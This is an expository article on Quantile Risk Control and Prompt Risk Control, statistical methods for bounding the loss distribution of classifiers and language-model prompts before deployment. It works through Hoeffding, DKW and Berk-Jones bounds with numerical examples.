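# Quantile Risk Control and Prompt Risk Control for Language Models

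## Losses, risks and the promise of risk control

Quantile Risk Control and Prompt Risk Control are statistical procedures for deciding, from a limited test, whether a machine-learning system performs well enough to deploy. Both use a sample of already scored outputs to compute an upper limit on how badly the system will do in use, together with the probability that this limit is wrong. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) deals mainly with image and text classifiers, where the deployer has to set a threshold on the model's scores. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to large language models, where the deployer has to choose a prompt, meaning the instructions and examples sent to the model with each user's query.

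In a typical case, an organisation wants to launch a chatbot and has written five instructions and five sample exchanges, which combine into 25 candidate prompts. It wants helpful answers, but it also requires that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. It can run every candidate on a few hundred representative queries and score the responses. The usual practice of choosing the prompt with the best average score can go wrong in two ways. A good average can hide a small share of very bad responses, and the sampled queries may by luck have been easier than those that users will send. The first problem can be addressed by measuring something more suitable than the average, and the second by using a statistical bound.

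### From single losses to a risk measure

A loss is a score for one output, usually between 0 and 1, where lower is better. For example, the loss can be a classifier's toxicity rating for a response. ROUGE measures the overlap between a generated summary and one written by a person, and higher is better, so the loss is 1 minus ROUGE. For code generation, the loss can be 0 if at least one of ten attempts passes all the tests and 1 if none does.

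A risk measure is a single number computed from the distribution of losses over all queries. Zollo and colleagues use "loss" for the score of a single response and "risk" for a prompt's value on such a measure. The distinction is useful because two organisations may agree on how to score toxicity and still disagree about risk, if one cares about the typical response and the other about the worst tenth.

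The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the loss, F(x), is the share of losses that are at most x. The quantile function, F⁻¹(β), reverses this by giving the β-quantile, the smallest value that at least a share β of losses do not exceed. The 0.5-quantile is the median. In finance, a loss quantile is called value at risk (VaR), and the average loss over the worst 1−β share of outputs is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Snell and colleagues add the VaR interval, the average of the quantiles between two levels. It suits a deployer who is willing to leave out some outliers but does not know exactly where to set the cutoff.

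All of these, and the ordinary mean, are cases of one formula:

R(F) = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp

Here ψ(p) is a nonnegative weight function that integrates to 1, so the formula is a weighted average of the losses at all quantile levels p. Any measure of this form is a quantile-based risk measure. Equal weights give the mean, because sorting the losses does not change their average. More weight near p = 1 emphasizes the worst outputs.

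The measures can differ widely. For example, suppose prompt A gives every user a loss of 0.05, while prompt B gives 95% of users a loss of 0 and the other 5% a loss of 1.

| Risk measure | Weight ψ(p) | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 at every level | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| VaR at β = 0.925 | all weight on the single level β | 0.05 | 0 |
| VaR interval from 0.90 to 0.97 | 1/(β_max − β_min) between the two levels, 0 elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.29 |
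| CVaR at β = 0.9 | 1/(1−β) from β upwards, 0 below | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The two prompts have the same mean loss, although prompt B fails completely for one user in twenty. Prompt B has the better VaR at level 0.925, because 95% of its users get a perfect response. The VaR at a given level does not depend on how bad the losses beyond that level are, so B's VaR would still be 0 if its failures had a loss of 0.1 instead of 1. VaR can also jump when the level changes slightly, as B's does from 0 at level 0.95 to 1 at level 0.96. CVaR at level 0.9 is the average loss over the worst tenth of users. Under prompt B, half of those users have a loss of 1 and the other half have a loss of 0, so the CVaR is 0.5.

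Which prompt to deploy also depends on what a loss of 1 means. If it means a useless answer, after which the user will simply ask again, B may well be preferable. If it means dangerous medical advice, the 5% matters most, and neither the mean nor the VaR at 0.925 would have shown it.

### What the guarantee states

The deployer fixes two numbers in advance. The risk limit α is the highest value of the risk measure that is acceptable. The failure probability δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee is false. If R is the true risk in deployment of the prompt or threshold that the procedure approves, the guarantee reads:

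P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random draw of the validation set, the scored examples from which the deployer computes the bound. Each prompt's true risk is fixed but unknown. If the deployer repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh queries, they would approve a prompt whose risk exceeds α in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. For any particular sample, the conclusion is either true or false, and the deployer cannot tell which from the data.

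If the organisation with the chatbot sets δ = 0.05, the 92.5% in its requirement is a share of responses, while the 95% is a share of the validation sets it might have drawn. Even when the guarantee holds, up to 7.5% of responses may have a toxicity above 0.05, and nothing limits how toxic those are. Zollo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to the population of queries, not to any individual user.

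Sometimes no candidate qualifies. The method in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a direct forerunner, abstains in that case, and Prompt Risk Control likewise returns an empty set. This does not prove that every candidate is bad, because the sample may have been too small to show that a good one is good.

In practice, the bounds tend to fail less often than δ allows. Snell and colleagues used several methods to bound the VaR interval from 0.6 to 0.9, with a single fixed threshold and δ = 0.05. They counted failures over 1,000 random splits of two datasets, one of images and one of Reddit comments. Each method's bound fell below the loss on the held-out data in at most 5 of the 1,000 splits, where δ would have permitted 50. They attribute the slack to the method's generality, since a bound that must hold for every possible distribution of losses will be too cautious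 for most of the distributions that occur.

All of these methods assume that the validation examples are independent draws from the same distribution of queries that the system will face in deployment. Nothing else about the distribution needs to be known, which is why the literature calls such methods distribution-free. The model can be a black box behind a company's interface. As Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, only the validation data and the deployment data have to come from the same distribution, so the data used to build the model may come from anywhere.

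It is hard to make validation data match the data a model will receive in use. Ten queries from each of fifty users are not 500 independent draws from the population of users. Queries that staff wrote for a trial run may differ from what the public will ask. The outputs must match too. Zollo and colleagues require the same temperature (the setting that governs how random a model's answers are) in validation and in use. If the provider updates the model without notice, the validation outputs no longer represent those in use.

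### Bounding the mean

The mean is the easiest risk measure to bound, and the simplest tool for it is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let μ be the true mean loss and X̄ the mean over n validation losses, all between 0 and 1. Then the chance that the sample mean falls short of the true mean by ε or more is limited:

P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1−δ:

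μ ≤ X̄ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055, so a deployer with a risk limit of 0.1 can approve a prompt only if its mean loss on the sample is at most about 0.045. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 for higher confidence raises the margin only to 0.068.

Hoeffding's margin does not depend on the sample mean, so it is wider than necessary when the mean is small. Losses between 0 and 1 that average 0.05 cannot vary much, because most of them have to be close to 0. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound uses this fact. For each possible value of the true mean, it computes an upper limit on the probability of seeing a sample mean as low as the observed one, using two methods and taking the lower result. The first method is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, in which the margin narrows as the mean approaches 0. The second,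 from Vidmantas Bentkus, compares the losses with n independent pass-or-fail trials and multiplies the resulting probability by e, about 2.7, to cover losses other than 0 and 1. The bound is the largest true mean for which the upper limit is at least δ. For 500 losses with a sample mean of 0.05, the bound is about 0.075, compared with 0.105 from Hoeffding's simple formula.

Zollo and colleagues compared the two bounds on programming tasks, using CodeLlama-7b, an open model that writes code. The loss was 0 if any of ten attempts passed the tests. In each of 100 trials, they drew 500 tasks for validation, computed both bounds at δ = 0.05, and compared them with the average loss on the remaining tasks. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound was tighter and close to the held-out average, both for a bare instruction and for a prompt with three worked examples. Because the prompt was already fixed, the guarantee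 needed no more data than an ordinary benchmark run.

Even the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound depends on the data only through the sample mean. Prompt A's constant losses and prompt B's rare large losses would therefore get the same bound if their samples had the same mean, although A's losses leave much less uncertainty about the true mean. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend an exact binomial calculation when every loss is 0 or 1, as under prompt B. For 25 failures in 500, this gives a bound of about 0.069. For losses that take values in between, they recommend a bound from Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which processes the losses one at a time and tightens when their variance is low.

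The Hoeffding-Bentkus and Waudby-Smith-Ramdas methods can give very different bounds on the mean loss. Snell and colleagues tested both on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model has to name the objects, with 500 validation examples and a correction for choosing among 500 thresholds. Hoeffding-Bentkus guaranteed a mean loss of at most 0.097, and Waudby-Smith-Ramdas guaranteed at most 0.055. The mean loss on the test data was 0.048.

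These inequalities are useful because the textbook interval from the normal distribution, though simpler and usually narrower, has the correct error rate only for large samples. It is unreliable when failures are rare, as they tend to be in safety questions. If a prompt fails once in a thousand queries, about nine in ten samples of 100 queries will contain no failures. The sample mean and estimated spread are then both 0, so the textbook upper bound is also 0, which is below the true failure rate. Bates and colleagues simulated a million samples from each of several distributions and found this kind of shortfall, especially when the true mean was small and the sample was not large.

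Their simulations also give a rough idea of how much data a useful bound requires. For a bound within 10% of the true mean, around 1,000 examples suffice when the risk limit is 0.1, a few thousand when it is 0.01, and about 10,000 when it is 0.001. A few hundred examples can therefore support a loose limit on the mean, but hardly a strict one.

Bates and colleagues show that if a loss has no upper limit, no useful bound on its mean is possible without further assumptions. A very large loss that occurs once in a million queries could dominate the true mean but be absent from almost every sample.

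### Where the method comes from

Guarantees of this form go back to the tolerance regions of the 1940s. A tolerance region is a range that contains, say, 90% of future observations, with 99% probability over the sample used to compute it. The 90% corresponds to the quantile level here, and the 99% to 1−δ.

A second line of work began between 1996 and 1999, when Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed what is now called conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes its most common form, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. To decide how large the sets must be, one scores how badly the model did on each of a few hundred fresh calibration examples and uses a high quantile of those scores as the cut-off.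 The sets then contain the right label with at least the chosen probability, though only on average over possible draws of the calibration examples.

Bates and colleagues combined prediction sets with the high-probability guarantee of tolerance regions, and replaced the question of whether the right label is in the set with a general loss. In their example of reading brain scans, the loss is 100 for leaving out a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out a normal result. Their proof requires the loss to shrink as the sets grow, so that the settings run in order from risky to safe, but 25 prompts have no such order. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues removed this requirement by treating each setting as a separate hypothesis to test.

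The methods worked out in both papers bound the mean loss. Quantile-based risk measures were already used in finance and insurance, where Kevin Dowd showed in 2010 how to turn an estimated CDF into confidence intervals for them. According to Snell and colleagues, his approach lacked a way to bound the CDF itself from a finite sample. They supplied one, and bounds on the mean, the VaR, the CVaR and every other measure of the family follow from that single bound. Zollo and colleagues then applied such guarantees to prompts instead of thresholds, which they believe had not been done before.

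## Bounding the whole loss distribution from a sample

A bound on the mean covers only one risk measure. Quantile Risk Control instead bounds the loss CDF, which determines every quantile-based risk measure. The deployer doesn't know the true CDF, F, but can use the validation set to construct a CDF lower bound, a curve that is at or below F at every loss value with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the validation set. A low curve is cautious because it understates the share of responses with low loss. For example, if the curve is 0.6 at a toxicity of 0.05 and the bound holds, then at least 60% of responses have a toxicity of 0.05 or less.

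For one fixed threshold or prompt, Snell and colleagues build and use the curve in four steps:

1. Choose a test statistic, meaning a single number that measures how far a sorted sample strays from its expected position.
2. From n and δ, compute the critical value, which is the size of deviation that the bound has to allow for.
3. Sort the validation losses into X(1) ≤ … ≤ X(n). Use the critical value to attach a number b(i) to each X(i), so that F(X(i)) ≥ b(i) for all i together with probability at least 1−δ. Join these points into the lowest possible step curve.
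4. Take any weight function ψ and compute the risk measure from the step curve as if it were the true CDF. The result is an upper bound on the true risk.

The first two steps need no data, and the deployer can repeat the fourth for as many risk measures as they like.

### Why a lower curve gives a higher risk

The fourth step depends on a short argument, which is Theorem 2 in the paper. Let G be a CDF that is at or below F everywhere. Pick a quantile level p, and let x be the p-quantile of G, the smallest value at which G reaches p. Then

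F(x) ≥ G(x) ≥ p

so at least a share p of the true losses are no larger than x. The p-quantile of F is the smallest value with this property, so it cannot be larger than x. This holds at every level p:

F⁻¹(p) ≤ G⁻¹(p)

The weight ψ(p) is never negative, so the inequality still holds after multiplying both sides by ψ(p) and integrating over p from 0 to 1. The left side becomes the true risk R(F), and the right side becomes R(G), the number the deployer reports.

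The argument fails for measures with negative weights. Suppose a deployer wants to limit the gap between the 0.9-quantile and the median, so that the worse-off users are not too far behind the typical one. G overstates both quantiles, and if it overstates the median by more, the gap computed from G will be smaller than the true gap. To bound such a difference, the deployer also needs a curve that lies above F.

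### Why the same b(i) work for every distribution

The numbers b(i) depend only on i, n and δ, so the deployer can compute them without knowing the shape of F. To see why, suppose first that F is continuous and strictly increasing. For a random loss X, F(X) is the rank of X within its distribution. A rank of 0.3 means that 30% of losses are at or below X. Whatever the distribution looks like, a random loss has a 30% chance of ranking in the lowest 30%, and the same holds for every other share. F(X) is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

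Sorting the losses also sorts their ranks, so F(X(1)), …, F(X(n)) have exactly the same joint distribution as n uniform random numbers in increasing order, U(1) ≤ … ≤ U(n). Toxicity scores and summarization losses have very different distributions, but in a sample of ten of either, the rank of the largest falls below 0.6 with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

A computer can therefore find suitable b(i) before anyone scores an output. It draws ten uniform numbers, sorts them, repeats this many times, and searches for values b(1) to b(10) such that all ten sorted numbers are at or above their limits in 95% of the repetitions. Many sets of limits meet this condition. Raising b(10) makes the curve tighter for large losses, but some of the other limits must then be lowered to keep the overall failure probability at 5%. The test statistic chosen in the first step determines how this 5% is divided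 among the ten limits.

Many losses are not continuous, such as the 0 or 1 for passing or failing a coding task. Suppose 80% of losses are 0 and 20% are 1. One can generate such a loss by drawing a uniform number U and returning 0 if U is at most 0.8 and 1 otherwise. If U is 0.3, the loss is 0, and F(0) is 0.8, which is more than 0.3. In general, F(X(i)) is at least as large as U(i), so whenever every U(i) is at or above its lower limit, every F(X(i)) is too. The guarantee therefore still holds, and the chance that the bound fails may be lower than δ. Snell and colleagues prove the continuous and general cases in their Theorem 4.

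### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov and DKW bounds

The simplest way to set the limits is to subtract the same amount from every sample share. It comes from the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

D = max over i of ( i/n − U(i) )

The fraction i/n is the share of the sample at or below X(i), and U(i) stands for the true share, so D is the largest amount by which the sample overstates how common small losses are. If d is the value that D exceeds with probability δ, the limits are b(i) = i/n − d. For n = 10 and δ = 0.05, d is about 0.369.

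Finding d exactly takes some computation. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a slightly larger value by a simple formula. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of the validation losses that are at most x. Then

P( Fₙ(x) − F(x) > ε for some x ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

b(i) = i/n − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with 0 in place of any negative value. For n = 10, the formula subtracts 0.387 instead of 0.369. For n = 500, the two differ by less than 0.001.

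The subtracted term is the same as Hoeffding's margin for the mean. For a single value x, Hoeffding's inequality already gives this margin, because Fₙ(x) is the average of n zeros and ones. The DKW inequality is stronger because the same margin holds for every x at once.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a weaker version in 1956. Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990, but his proof did not cover large failure probabilities, so Snell and colleagues state the bound for δ up to 1/2. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removed the restriction, confirming a conjecture from 1958. This makes little difference to a deployer, who is unlikely to accept a guarantee with a failure probability above 1/2.

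### Joining the points

The limits constrain F only at the observed losses. Between those losses, the deployer knows only that F, like any CDF, never decreases. The lowest curve that satisfies the limits therefore stays at b(i) from X(i) until it jumps to b(i+1) at X(i+1). It is 0 below X(1), and it stays at b(n) from X(n) until the largest possible loss, where every CDF must equal 1. Snell and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that any CDF that satisfies the limits lies on or above this curve.

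*A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) calls this curve the conservative completion. It has the highest mean of all the CDFs that pass through the given points, because it puts the probability as far to the right as the points allow. For example, a loss that could be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30 counts as 0.30.

The loss needs a known maximum because of the stretch of the curve after X(n), the largest observed loss. Under the DKW formula, b(n) is always less than 1, so the remaining probability, 1 − b(n), may lie beyond X(n). The curve places all of it at the maximum. Without a maximum, the upper bounds on the mean and the CVaR would be infinite. Quantiles at levels up to b(n) do not need a maximum, because their bounds are losses from the sample.

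*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the DKW inequality to analyse computer simulations of random systems. In 100 runs of one model, the quantity of interest averaged 13.11. It had no known upper limit, so the runs gave only a lower bound on its mean, 10.08. But they gave both a lower bound of 9 and an upper bound of 11 on its 0.3-quantile.

### Ten losses worked through

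Suppose a deployer has ten validation losses: 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The largest possible loss is 1, and δ is 0.05. The DKW formula subtracts 0.387 from each sample share. Where two losses are equal, the curve takes the higher of their limits.

| Loss x | Share of the sample at or below x | Step curve G(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.113 |
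| 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.213 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.313 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.413 |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.513 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In effect, the curve replaces the lowest 38.7% of the sample (the three smallest losses and most of the fourth) with losses of 1. Every bound follows from this altered sample. The table below compares these bounds with the values in the original sample and with the bounds from 500 losses in the same proportions, for which the subtraction is only 0.055.

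| Risk measure | Value in the sample | Bound from 10 losses | Bound from 500 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.113 | 0.497 | 0.168 |
| VaR at β = 0.9 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| CVaR at β = 0.9 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |

The step curve first reaches 0.5 at a loss of 0.30, so its median is 0.30. In general, the DKW bound on the β-quantile is X(k), the kth smallest loss, where k is n × (β + the subtraction), rounded up. Here 10 × (0.5 + 0.387) is 8.87, so the bound is the ninth smallest loss. With so few losses, the deployer has to choose one near the largest to be confident that it is at least the true median.

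For the mean, one multiplies each loss by the height of the curve's jump at that point and adds the results:

0.02 × 0.113 + 0.1 × (0.03 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60) + 1 × 0.387 ≈ 0.497

Losses of 1 contribute most of this total (0.387), although none occurred in the sample. If the same ten losses came from a score that could go up to 10, the bound on the mean would be about 3.98, while the bound on the median would stay at 0.30. A deployer who cares about the mean or the tail should therefore avoid a loss scale with a maximum far above typical losses.

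Hoeffding's formula gives 0.113 + 0.387 = 0.500. The bound from the whole curve improves on this by only 0.003, because it replaces negative limits with 0. T. W. Anderson proposed this way of bounding the mean in 1969, and Learned-Miller and Thomas prove that the resulting bound is never worse than Hoeffding's.

The bounds on the VaR and CVaR at level 0.9 are vacuous. The curve gets no higher than 0.613 before the maximum loss, so its quantiles at all levels above 0.613 equal 1, and so does their average over the worst tenth. Any distribution-free method would have trouble with only ten losses, because the chance that all ten fall below the true 0.9-quantile is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and such a sample contains no information about how bad the worst tenth is. With 29 losses this chance is below 5%, but the DKW formula needs 150 losses to give a bound on the 0.9-quantile that is below the maximum,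 600 for the 0.95-quantile, and about 15,000 for the 0.99-quantile.

The chatbot owner who wants at least 92.5% of responses to have a toxicity of no more than 0.05 would need at least 267 queries. With 500 queries and one fixed prompt, the curve reaches 0.925 at a toxicity of 0.05 only if at least 98% of the sampled responses are at or below that toxicity. The owner can therefore approve the prompt if no more than 10 of the 500 responses exceed 0.05. A prompt that only just met the requirement would produce about 37 such responses, so a prompt has to be well above the requirement to pass.

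A larger sample does not always close the gap between a quantile and its bound. Budde and colleagues give the example of a quantity that is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, because exactly half of the values are at most 1. However large the sample, a valid lower bound on the CDF at 1 will nearly always be a little below 0.5, and the bound on the median is then 2. The same would happen to the bound on the 0.9-quantile of a pass-or-fail loss if the prompt failed on exactly 10% of tasks. Measures that average over a range of quantile levels, such as the VaR interval, do not jump like this.

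### Changing the risk measure afterwards

All the bounds from one curve are true whenever the curve lies at or below F, so the chance that any of them is false is at most δ. If the deployer instead computed separate bounds on the mean, the median and the CVaR, each with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 15%. To bring it back to 5%, they would have to divide δ by three, accept wider margins, and choose the three measures in advance.

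One curve lets the deployer decide what to report after looking at the data. Snell and colleagues consider an external auditor who changes the reporting requirements, or several stakeholders who each want a different guarantee for the same model. A company might approve a chatbot based on its mean loss, and a regulator might later ask about the VaR at level 0.8. The company can answer from the stored curve without collecting new data or applying a further correction. This is true even if the company chose the model setting by one measure and reports another, provided the curves already allow for the number of candidates.

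This freedom covers only the choice of ψ. A new loss score needs a new curve, because the old one describes the distribution of a different quantity. The deployer also has to fix δ and the test statistic before looking at the losses. Computing several kinds of curve, each with failure probability δ, and reporting whichever gave the lowest risk would raise the chance of error above δ.

The flexibility also makes the bounds more cautious than they need to be for any single measure. The curve fails if it rises above F at even one point, although a small crossing would change many risk measures little or not at all. Snell and colleagues found that, over 1,000 random splits, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve rose above the held-out CDF 31 times on the image dataset and 28 times on the Reddit comments, while its bound on the VaR interval never failed. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Occupancy-based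 Quantile Risk Control* that bounding the CDF first tends to overestimate the risk.

When the deployer cares only about the mean, a dedicated bound can be much tighter. A method Gaffke proposed in 2005 replaces the b(i) in the step curve with sorted random uniform numbers, completes the curve and computes its mean. The bound is the 95th percentile of the means from many such draws. For the ten losses above, it is about 0.36 instead of 0.497.

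Learned-Miller and Thomas arrived at the same bound independently, but could only conjecture that it was valid for every distribution. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas proved the conjecture in 2026. In every setting the paper simulated, Gaffke's interval was the shortest of those compared. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) describes one way to get a better mean bound from a given CDF lower bound. Its bound has a lower expected value than Anderson's.

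The bound is least precise in the tail. In Snell and colleagues' MS-COCO experiment, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve gave an upper bound of 0.142 on the mean loss, about three times the actual mean. Its bound on the CVaR at level 0.9 was 0.971, while the actual value was 0.228. Correcting for 500 candidate thresholds raises the amount subtracted from the empirical distribution function to about 0.096, so the curve assigns a loss of 1 to about 96% of the worst tenth.

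Much of this subtraction is unnecessary at the top of the curve. In samples of 500, the share of losses below the true median has a standard deviation of about 0.022, compared with about 0.004 for the share below the true 0.99-quantile. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve subtracts the same amount at both points. Berk-Jones bounds set each b(i) according to how much U(i) varies, so they subtract less near the top.

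## Tighter bounds for the worst outcomes

A more precise bound on the tail starts from the exact distribution of each sorted uniform number. U(i) is at most u exactly when at least i of the n numbers are at most u. Each number is at most u with probability u, so

P( U(i) ≤ u ) = P( Binomial(n, u) ≥ i )

where Binomial(n, u) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability u. This distribution of U(i) has the name Beta(i, n−i+1). Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, give its mean and variance:

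mean = i / (n+1)

variance = i(n−i+1) / ( (n+1)²(n+2) )

The variance is smallest at the two ends. With 500 numbers, U(500) has a standard deviation of 0.002, about a tenth of U(250)'s. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve subtracts 0.055 everywhere, so b(500) = 0.945. U(500) falls below 0.945 only if all 500 numbers do, which has a probability of 0.945⁵⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion. U(250) falls below its limit of 0.445 with a probability of about 0.8%.

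*Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (Gontscharuk, Landwehr and Finner, 2016) calls the error probability at a single order statistic its local level. The local levels of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test stay above zero in the central range no matter how large the sample is. Nearly all of the permitted 5% error probability therefore goes to the middle of the curve, where it is little use to a deployer worried about the worst outcomes.

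### One quantile from one order statistic

A deployer who cares about a single VaR does not need a whole curve. They can use one of the sorted losses, X(k), as the upper bound on the β-quantile, and the only question is how large k has to be. X(k) is too low only if at least k of the losses lie below the true quantile. Each loss does so with probability at most β, so

P( X(k) < β-quantile ) ≤ P( Binomial(n, β) ≥ k )

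The deployer takes the smallest k for which the right-hand side is at most δ. Samuel Wilks introduced this rule in 1941, and *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark for newer methods.

For 500 losses, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the 461st smallest loss has a 5.5% chance of falling below the true 0.9 quantile, and the 462nd has a 3.9% chance. The bound is therefore the 462nd smallest loss, while the DKW formula gives the 478th.

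For the chatbot owner with the 92.5% requirement, testing one fixed prompt on 500 queries, the binomial rule allows 27 responses with a toxicity above 0.05, while the DKW rule allows 10. If a prompt's true rate of such responses is only 2%, which is far better than required, it would pass the DKW rule in about 58% of samples and the binomial rule in almost all of them.

Because k has to be a whole number, the failure probability is usually somewhat below δ, here 3.9% instead of 5%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* calls this a major limitation of the rule, though with 500 losses it shifts the bound by at most one rank. A more serious restriction is that the bound covers only the level chosen in advance. If a regulator later asks about a different quantile, the same calculation doesn't give the deployer a valid answer.

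### The smallest sample that can bound a quantile

The largest available k is n, so the largest observed loss is the last resort. It falls below the β-quantile only if all n losses do, which has a probability of at most βⁿ. The sample can therefore support a bound only if

βⁿ ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(β)

With fewer examples, the only valid bound is the largest possible loss. The table lists the minimum number of examples for δ = 0.05, next to the number at which the DKW bound first falls below the largest possible loss.

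| Quantile level β | Minimum n, largest loss as the bound | Minimum n for the DKW formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 150 |
| 0.925 | 39 | 267 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The minimum number of examples is roughly 3/(1−β), so bounding an outcome ten times rarer takes ten times as many, compared with a hundred times as many using the DKW formula.

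No distribution-free method can work with fewer examples than the middle column lists. Suppose a prompt has a loss of 0 on slightly less than a share β of queries and a loss of 1 on the rest. Its β-quantile is 1, but a sample of n queries contains only zeros with probability close to βⁿ. A method that reported anything below 1 for an all-zero sample would be wrong with about that probability, which is more than δ when n is below the minimum. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) gives a general formula for the sample size that covers two-sided limits and bounds other than the largest observation. The formula uses the Beta distribution, whatever the shape of the data.

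A sample of the minimum size is rarely enough, because a single bad response rules out the prompt. With 39 queries, the chatbot owner can approve a prompt only if no response has a toxicity above 0.05. The prompt with a true rate of 2% would pass only 45% of the time. With 62 queries, one response may exceed 0.05, and the same prompt would pass about 65% of the time. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) describes the same trade-off for contamination measurements: using a lower-ranked observation as the bound takes more data, but the bound varies less from sample to sample.

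### The Berk-Jones curve

To bound the CVaR, or several quantiles at once, the deployer needs limits on many order statistics together. Robert Berk and Douglas Jones proposed a suitable test statistic in 1979. Instead of comparing the deviations of the U(i) directly, it converts each into a probability, namely the chance that a number with U(i)'s distribution would come out as low as it did. The statistic is the smallest of these n probabilities:

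M = min over i of P( Beta(i, n−i+1) ≤ U(i) )

The Berk-Jones statistic is based on the deviation "which is most statistically significant", as Moscovich and colleagues put it, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is based on the largest.

Let s be the critical value, below which M falls with probability δ. Then b(i) is the s-quantile of Beta(i, n−i+1), and every order statistic has the same probability s of falling below its limit. Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021), in *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, use this property to draw error bands on diagnostic plots, so that the bands are equally sensitive in every part of the distribution.

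With 500 losses and δ = 0.05, setting s to 0.05/500, or 0.0001, would give a valid bound but a looser one than necessary. Neighbouring order statistics tend to be low together, so many of the failures coincide, and a larger s can still keep the overall failure probability at 5%. A large-sample formula that Weine and colleagues give for the two-sided version suggests a value of about 0.0013.

With this value, b(500) is about 0.987, compared with 0.945 for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov curve. The curve then assigns the maximum loss of 1 to 1.3% of outputs instead of 5.5%. In a bound on the CVaR at level 0.9, about 13% of the worst tenth of outputs are assigned this loss, instead of 55%.

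Tightening the bounds on the highest quantiles loosens the bounds on the middle ones. The next table shows which of 500 sorted losses each method uses as its upper bound on a quantile, with δ = 0.05. The Berk-Jones ranks are approximate because they depend on the estimate of s.

| Quantile | Single order statistic | Kolmogorov-Smirnov / DKW | Berk-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 269th | 278th | about 284th |
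| 0.9 | 462nd | 478th | about 470th |
| 0.98 | 496th | maximum possible loss | about 499th |

The single order statistic has the lowest rank in every row, but each of its entries uses the full 5% for one quantile, while the other two columns hold for all quantiles together. A chatbot owner who wants to bound the whole curve could accept about 20 responses with toxicity above 0.05, twice as many as under DKW.

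Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, observed the same pattern when they compared two-sided DKW and Berk-Jones bands on one system configuration. The Berk-Jones band was narrower in the tails and wider around the centre. It gave the stronger guarantee at most of the levels they examined, though DKW's was slightly stronger at some intermediate levels. Farzaneh and Simeone used an approximate form of the Berk-Jones statistic. Berk and Jones introduced both the exact and approximate forms, the latter because the tails of a Beta distribution were hard to compute in 1979. Much of the literature uses the name Berk-Jones for the approximation, although Moscovich and colleagues argue that modern computers have made the approximation unnecessary. Snell and colleagues use the exact form. Lutz Dümbgen and Jon Wellner have since narrowed the band further,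 according to *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023).

### Computing the critical value

The Berk-Jones limits have no shortcut like the DKW formula, so a computer has to search for s by bisection:

1. Pick a trial value of s and compute b(1) to b(n) from the Beta distributions.
2. Compute the non-crossing probability, which is the chance that all n sorted uniform numbers are at or above their limits.
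3. If this probability is below 1−δ, try a smaller s, and otherwise a larger one. Each trial halves the interval that contains the critical value, so twenty trials narrow it by a factor of about a million.

The second step is the hard one because the sorted numbers depend on each other. The computer handles this by counting, since U(i) is at or above b(i) exactly when fewer than i of the uniform numbers lie below b(i). It goes through the limits from smallest to largest. At each limit it stores, for every possible count k, the probability that exactly k numbers lie below the limit and that the condition held at every earlier limit.

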